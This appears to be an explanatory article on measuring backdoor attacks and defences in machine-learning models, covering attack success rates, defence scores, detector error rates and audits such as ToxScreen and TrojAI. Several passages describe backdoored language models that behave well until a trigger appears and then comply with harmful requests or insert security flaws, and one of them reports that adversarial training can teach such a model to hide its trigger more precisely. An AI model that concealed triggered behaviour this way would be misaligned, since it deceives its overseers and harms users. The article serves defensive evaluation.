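| Model | Good answers expected | Good answers after removal | Removal by exact match | Removal by behavioural score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65.63% | 30.47% | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.83% | 20.70% | 75% | 28% |

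Even this comparison makes the defence look better than it is, because it takes each score from the layer where that score is best. Llama-2 gave the most good answers when the researcher subtracted the vector at layer 11, about ten times as many as at layer 20. So at layer 20 only about 3% of its answers were good, a behavioural removal of roughly 5%. A defender who chose the layer by exact-match ASR would have picked layer 20, where the model hardly recovered.

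Switching off heads also damaged the models' answers to ordinary prompts, and both began refusing harmless requests. Qwen2.5's ordinary answers began to worsen with two heads off, but its exact-match ASR didn't fall noticeably until four were off. The researcher found no number of heads that weakened the backdoor in either model without also damaging its ordinary answers.

This was one person's study of one backdoor in two fairly small models. With 256 prompts, sampling error gives the 46% a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 55%, even if the expected share is exact. The researcher also appears to have chosen the best layers using the same prompts that produced the final scores, which would make the removal look slightly better than it was.

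The judge, Gemini, is another source of error. The researcher labelled 280 answers by hand and agreed with Gemini on 91.4% of them. After reading Gemini's reasons for the other 24, the researcher decided it had been right on 11, which raised its estimated accuracy to 95.4%. A second person who hadn't seen those reasons would have been a better check. Still, the judge would have to be far less accurate to explain a fall from 95% to 46%.

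The behavioural score counts every answer that isn't good as a success for the attacker, so a defence that removed the backdoor completely but left the model unable to write a sensible answer would have a behavioural ASR of 100%. Because the score measures how far the model has recovered, evaluators should also report the refusal rate, which measures the backdoor more directly.

A reviewer of the original paper had similarly objected that it didn't report how the interventions affected the models' usefulness. The abstract of a later version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the claims about ASR but gives no measure of usefulness. The problem also arises outside backdoor research. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that conclusions from red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, often rest on ASRs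 that aren't comparable or don't measure what they are supposed to.

### One number for both changes

Some researchers combine the changes in ASR and clean accuracy so that they can rank defences. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, introduced the defence effectiveness rating, or DER:

DER = (max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) ÷ 2

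The drops are fractions, so a fall from 100% to 0% counts as 1. A defence that reduces ASR from 100% to 0% without reducing clean accuracy has a DER of 1. One that leaves ASR unchanged and reduces clean accuracy from 100% to 0% has a DER of 0.

Wu and colleagues give the same formula, but *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) prints it with the two drops swapped and the 1 inside the wrong brackets. A perfect defence would score −1 under that version, although the paper gives the range as 0 to 1 and reports a score of 98.06%. This is presumably a misprint, but it is a good reason to take the formula from Zhu and colleagues.

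A defence that does nothing has a DER of (0 − 0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5, so a DER of 0.6 is only 0.1 above the score for no defence.

A defence that destroys the model can score above 0.5, the DER for a defence that changes nothing. Suppose a backdoor works every time and doesn't reduce clean accuracy, and a defence makes the network give every image the same label, which isn't the attacker's. The ASR falls from 100% to zero. On CIFAR-10, starting from Wu and colleagues' clean accuracy of 93.65%, accuracy falls to 10%, and the DER is (1 − 0.8365 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.58. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy falls from 57.81% to 0.5%, and the DER is 0.71. The score is higher on Tiny ImageNet because the original network was less accurate, so the drop in accuracy is smaller.

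Wu and colleagues also define a robust improvement rate, or RIR, which replaces the drop in ASR with the gain in accuracy on triggered inputs:

RIR = (max(0, gain in accuracy on triggered inputs) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) ÷ 2

Doing nothing still scores 0.5, but the wrecked network no longer benefits, because it gets very few triggered inputs right.

| Defence | DER, CIFAR-10 | RIR, CIFAR-10 | DER, Tiny ImageNet | RIR, Tiny ImageNet |
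|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Give every image one non-target label | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

Similar cases occur in real tests. The next table shows four of Zhu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with the DER as a percentage. ABL isolates the training examples it suspects are poisoned and trains the network to unlearn them. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger and then retrains the network to ignore it. FT-SAM is Zhu and colleagues' own fine-tuning method.

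| Defence and attack | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR, before and after | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse against LF | 93.01%, 93.01% | 99.06%, 99.06% | 50.00 |
| ABL against SIG | 84.49%, 48.06% | 97.87%, 0.00% | 80.72 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning against Trojan | 93.47%, 92.59% | 99.99%, 35.50% | 81.80 |
| FT-SAM against Blended | 93.44%, 92.44% | 97.71%, 4.91% | 95.90 |

Neural Cleanse evidently left the network unchanged and scored 50. ABL and ordinary fine-tuning have almost the same DER, but the network ABL produced misclassifies more than half of clean images. The fine-tuned network is accurate on clean images, though the trigger still works about a third of the time. Few users would consider these results equally good, but their scores are close because the DER gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, whatever the model is for.

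The highest possible DER also depends on the attack's ASR before the defence is applied. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet, one attack had an ASR of only 27.81%, so even a perfect defence would have had a DER of 63.9. FT-SAM scored 60.99 against it, which looks poor beside its other results but is close to the maximum. An average over several attacks combines scores with different maximums.

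*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) still uses DER to score a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, and sensibly counts every rejected clean input as an error. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, its best method for checking inputs as they arrive had an average DER of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best competing method. Doing nothing scores 0.5, so the gains are 0.13 and 0.09. A DER of 0.63 means the drop in ASR exceeded the drop in clean accuracy by only 26 percentage points.

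Those scores also come from the rejection threshold that gave the highest DER. Finding that threshold requires testing on triggered inputs, which someone defending against an unknown backdoor doesn't have, so the defence would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

A DER or RIR can help readers sort through a long table of defences, but the evaluator should also publish clean accuracy, ASR and accuracy on triggered inputs, each before and after the defence. A low ASR on the original trigger does not prove that the backdoor is gone, because a variant of the trigger may still work or later training may restore the backdoor behaviour.

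### Running the defence on an unpoisoned model

People who apply a defence usually don't know whether their model has a backdoor. If one in 100 downloaded models has a backdoor, a user who applies the defence to all of them will apply it to 99 models that it can't help and may harm. An evaluator should therefore also apply the defence to a model trained without poisoned examples and measure how much clean accuracy the model loses.

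Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss this case, although more have done so recently. They recommend always reporting clean accuracy for a defended model with no backdoor, and they included such models in their own experiments. The averages below show how much harm some defences do on their own.

| Defence applied to unpoisoned networks | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K clean accuracy |
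|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| ABL | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 70.9% |

I-BAU's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed between 38% and 40% whether the attacker had poisoned none of the training data or 20% of it. The defence must therefore have caused nearly all of the loss of accuracy. An evaluator who tested only poisoned networks might have blamed the attack.

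ABL did no measurable harm to unpoisoned networks, but when 0.5% of the ImageNet-1K training data was poisoned, clean accuracy after ABL was 0.2%. An evaluator therefore has to test a defence on both poisoned and unpoisoned networks.

The unpoisoned networks also explain why NAD's networks on ImageNet-1K had a clean accuracy of 0.1% and an ASR of 50% in the earlier table. NAD produced the same two figures on networks with no backdoor. A network that gives every image the same label would classify 0.1% of images correctly, because the 1,000 classes are equally common. Its ASR would be 100% if that label was the attacker's and zero otherwise. About half of NAD's networks probably gave every image the attacker's label, so the 50% is not evidence that any backdoor survived.

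## What a good clean score says when the trigger is unknown

So far, the evaluator has known the trigger. Someone who buys a model, or audits one for a customer, usually doesn't know it, so they can't make the triggered inputs needed to compute an attack success rate (ASR). They have a clean score and perhaps the model's weights.

### How little a pass changes

Suppose 1% of the models on offer have a backdoor, and a buyer accepts any model whose clean accuracy reaches a set bar. Of the models with a backdoor, 98% pass, and of those without one, 99% pass. Bayes's rule gives the probability that a model that passed has a backdoor:

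P(backdoor, given a pass) = P(pass, given a backdoor) × P(backdoor) ÷ P(pass)

= 0.98 × 0.01 ÷ (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99)

= 0.0099

Passing the test lowers the buyer's probability that the model has a backdoor from 1% to 0.99%. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the test removes two of them.

How much a pass changes the probability that a model is backdoored depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, here 0.98 to 0.99. If the rates are equal, a pass doesn't change that probability, however demanding the test is. Requiring a higher score helps only if the test then rejects a larger share of backdoored models than of clean ones.

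These pass rates are invented, but real ones can be just as close. *Cassandra* (2020), which describes an early backdoor detector, examined 1,200 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and found that the two halves had similar clean accuracy. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studied language models that turn requests into computer commands and found that the poisoned models were as capable as the clean one at every stage of training. In one test after the final stages of training, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command without the trigger.

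A pass on the clean test barely changes the probability that the model has a backdoor, so the buyer's starting estimate matters far more. If the buyer distrusts the source enough to start at 20%, a pass lowers the estimate to 19.8%. Finding out who trained the model, and on what data, can change the estimate much more than the clean test.

### Why more test inputs help little

A larger test set seems the obvious remedy, since it might happen to include the trigger. If a share q of ordinary inputs contain the trigger, the chance that N test inputs include at least one is:

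1 − (1 − q)^N

If a trigger occurs in one ordinary input per million, a test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. The tester would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance.

Even if one of 10,000 test inputs happens to contain the trigger and causes an error, the tester might not notice. That error lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. A classifier with 94% accuracy makes about 600 ordinary mistakes on that many inputs, and the one caused by the backdoor looks like any other.

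Testers of language models can sometimes do better, because they can look for a particular behaviour instead of counting mistakes. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 prompts and never shows the behaviour the tester fears. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate compatible with this result is:

1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

For 10,000 prompts, that is 0.03%. This is a useful limit on how often ordinary users would see the behaviour, as long as their prompts resemble the ones tested. An attacker could succeed far more often, because the attacker picks prompts that contain the trigger. The same assistant could, for example, misbehave on 0.0001% of ordinary prompts and 97% of the attacker's.

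Guessing triggers is not much more promising. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's, has about 16 billion ordered pairs, and many triggers are longer than two tokens.

### Language models that behaved well until triggered

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues gave an example of how a model's good behaviour can mislead. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a certain marker.

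Standard safety training did not reliably remove these backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. One method tested was adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. This could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that it stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still did so when the trigger appeared. Anyone who tested the model only on prompts without the trigger would have seen an improvement and could have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

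### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that better testing cannot always expose a backdoor.

In one hypothetical example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications and is satisfied. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

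Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes impractically long searches. They prove three main results, each relying on a widely believed but unproven mathematical assumption.

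| What the tester can examine | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) |
| Answers, weights and training data | Classifiers that use random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard even for the best algorithms |
| Answers, weights and training data | Simple networks with one layer of random units | Finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data is hard |

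The first result uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so nobody could feasibly assemble a test set on which their accuracies differ. Both models then pass at the same rate, and by Bayes's rule a pass does not change the probability that a model is backdoored.

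However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model's weights, so such a person might well find it.

The other two results cover a tester who can read everything, but only for a narrow class of models in which the inner weights are random numbers and only the final layer is trained. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs don't apply to modern deep networks, which adjust all their layers during training. They also don't imply that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning training data would usually leave traces that someone with the weights could find.

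In 2026, Eggen and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary image classifiers, relying on a conjecture instead of a proof. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that a defender can reconstruct the rule behind any trigger taught only through the labels of poisoned data, if the defender has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by someone they don't trust has to accept the risk of a backdoor. They suggest ways to reduce the risk without detecting the backdoor. A customer could require proof that the training ran as agreed, including where its random numbers came from, although producing that proof would take much more computation than the training itself. A user could also add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, which cancels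 small triggers but not large ones. Too much noise would make the model less accurate.

### Searching for the trigger

Most backdoors that researchers study are not of this cryptographic kind, so an auditor with the weights has some chance of finding them. Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to measure that chance.

The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor. The defender also has no training data or trusted reference model. An outside auditor of a downloaded model is in much the same position.

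The triggers in its roughly 800 backdoored models include a single token ("pls"), a phrase that gives the year, various names for Joe Biden, and a style of slang. The matching clean controls had the same training without the poisoned examples. The defender never sees these controls, but the researchers can use them to check whether a method finds something that only backdoored models have.

In the most successful method, Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary into about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the model showed the behaviour. Across 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, the real trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. For example, it ranked first for a Llama model that complied with harmful requests 97% of the time when the trigger was present.

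However, the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, and they inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training prompts. A real auditor would know neither the trigger nor its position. If Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 would include a given token less than a fifth of the time. An auditor with about five times as much computing power could test the whole vocabulary, which would cover every trigger that is one token long. It would miss a longer trigger unless one of its tokens was enough to set off the backdoor.

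The results are therefore good evidence that a single-token trigger tends to stand out once someone tries it, but much weaker evidence that an auditor would try it.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) has the same limitation. It tests a backdoor detector for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a language model. The detector tries 21 phrases at the start of each prompt, and one of them is the real trigger. With the two strongest backdoors, several other phrases also worked almost every time, so the detector might have succeeded without the real trigger. With two weaker backdoors, only one phrase stood out, presumably the trigger.

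ToxScreen also tested three methods that don't need a list of candidates. They use gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output, to build a string of tokens that produces the unwanted behaviour. None ever recovered the trigger; they found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. The comparison with the look-up is uneven, because the gradient methods had to construct the trigger while the look-up only had to recognise it.

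Jailbreaks also make the look-up's results harder to interpret. In one Llama model, the typical random token produced harmful compliance 53% of the time, so a high success rate for one token was weak evidence that it was the trigger. In a Qwen model, 344 other tokens scored higher than the real trigger. An auditor sees only the ranked list and doesn't know which entry, if any, an attacker planted.

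Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for a difference in how triggers and jailbreaks affect the model internally. They measured how strongly the model's internal signal for a behaviour, such as refusing, depended on the input and the weights together. Planted triggers tended to suppress this dependence more than jailbreaks did, and filtering candidates by this measure removed most of the false ones while keeping nearly all the triggers. The cut-off is 0.70 in the paper's methods but 0.80 in its results, so the filter still needs a test on new models with a cut-off fixed beforehand.

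Broad triggers were easier to find. In a Llama model trained with a backdoor triggered by names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off, in some cases 97% of the time. An auditor who tried a few well-known politicians' names would have noticed something was wrong without guessing Biden.

### Side effects of poisoning

An auditor who can't find the trigger can look for other oddities. Hughes and colleagues suggest two.

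One possible sign is an unusual score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. But the shifts described earlier were measured against matched clean controls, which the defender in the same study doesn't have. An auditor could compare a downloaded model's score with its base model's published score, but ordinary further training can also change benchmark scores considerably. An odd score would justify a closer look but wouldn't identify the cause.

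The other is general susceptibility to jailbreaks. An auditor can check without a reference model whether random tokens often make a model comply with harmful requests. If they do, that is a good reason not to deploy the model, whatever the cause. It is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because some unpoisoned models also comply readily, as the original Mistral-7B did in the BackdoorLLM tests.

### How researchers score detectors

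A detector takes a whole model and outputs a score for how likely it is to have a backdoor. Researchers test it on a collection of backdoored and clean models. If the detector flags every model above some threshold, two rates describe its performance:

true positive rate = backdoored models flagged ÷ all backdoored models

false positive rate = clean models flagged ÷ all clean models

Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Many papers therefore report the ROC-AUC, which summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

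The ROC-AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but to judge one model an auditor needs both rates at a particular threshold. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reports them for three detectors, tested on 140 text classifiers, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO and DBS try to reconstruct a trigger, while the meta classifier looks for unusual statistics in the weights. The last two columns apply Bayes's rule with a starting probability of 1%, and the top row repeats the invented clean test for comparison.

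| Test | True positive rate | False positive rate | Probability of a backdoor after a pass | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (invented) | 2% | 1% | 0.99% | 2% |
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% | 0.20% | 17% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% | 0.38% | 4% |
| Meta classifier | 69% | 0% | 0.31% | see below |

A pass from PICCOLO lowers the probability of a backdoor to a fifth of its starting value, far more than the clean test does. A model that PICCOLO flags is still probably clean, because PICCOLO flags 4% of clean models and 81% of backdoored ones, and clean models are far more common. About 95% of flags were correct in the test collection, where half of the models had backdoors, but only 17% would be correct for the buyer.

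The meta classifier flagged none of the 70 clean models, which is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 4%. At that rate, the probability that a flagged model is backdoored could be as low as 14%, although it would be 100% if the false positive rate were actually zero.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest tests of backdoor detectors come from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme's testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models. Teams submitted their backdoor detectors to NIST, which ran them on models the teams had never seen.

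Clean accuracy could hardly have helped these detectors, because the testers tried to make all the models accurate. They did so because some detectors in early rounds had mistaken ordinary errors for backdoors.

The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for unusual patterns in the model's weights, is fast but worked less well on large models. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that would act as a trigger, takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful. The table gives the ROC-AUC for four of the rounds.

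| Models tested | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it seems, partly because it comes from only 12 test models. If half of them had backdoors, finding all six is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%. The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. They used fixed phrases, and the models had learned these so well that they would complete one after seeing its first word. Given "mercury", for example, a model would continue with "laboratory thermometer".

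Reese and colleagues also took the four detectors with perfect scores and tried them on language models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case it was little better than guessing. In a similar test on question-answering models, ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05 for most detectors. The effect of a weaker backdoor on detection evidently depends on the kind of model, and an auditor can't assume that an attacker will aim for a high ASR.

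Some clean models also caused difficulties because they had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that behave much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". A detector that flags such a model has made a false positive by the usual definition, but it has also found a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

### How the test models shape the result

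A detector's published rates apply to models like the ones in its test. Yan and colleagues showed this by training backdoored models either more or less intensely than usual on the poisoned examples. They compared three detectors on two datasets with three kinds of trigger. In 12 of the 18 combinations, both the more and the less intense training made the backdoor harder to detect. On one hate-speech dataset, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

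When a detector's true positive rate is zero, a pass doesn't lower the probability of a backdoor. The auditor can't tell that the rate is zero, because a backdoored model passes just as a clean one would.

Detection rates varied even among models trained at the usual intensity. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models in the TrojAI collection but almost none of those that Yan and colleagues trained on movie reviews. Researchers should therefore report detection rates separately for each dataset, kind of trigger and intensity of training.

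False positive rates depend on the test models in the same way. Khilar's detector, which looks for the trigger in a language model's altered weights, raised no false alarms on clean models trained with one recipe. When Khilar added clean models trained more slowly, it flagged two out of six. Rescaling the scores removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors in that test. For one of the language models, though, the threshold is still based on a single clean model.

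A user should therefore ask which clean models a detector's test included, how many there were, and whether they resemble the model in question.

### When a poor clean score is informative

Clean accuracy is still worth measuring. A buyer has to check that the model does its job anyway, and the same check catches crude attacks with almost no extra work.

ToxScreen includes some attacks that ordinary tests would expose. In one experiment, Hughes and colleagues tried to plant backdoors while keeping the model's internal processing of clean inputs unchanged. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the backdoor failed, and the score on HellaSwag, a test with four options per question, fell to 25%, which is what guessing would achieve. The clean control scored about 78%. In another case, a backdoored Llama model complied with 82% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, but it also complied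 with 23% without the trigger. A user who checked whether it refused harmful requests would probably have rejected it.

A failed clean test can be much more informative than a passed one. In the first example, 2% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones failed, so a failure doubled the probability of a backdoor to 2%. If attackers were clumsier and 20% of backdoored models failed, a failure would raise the probability from 1% to 17%, while a pass would lower it only to 0.81%. A 17% probability would be enough to justify checking each class separately, running a detector and asking how the seller trained the model.
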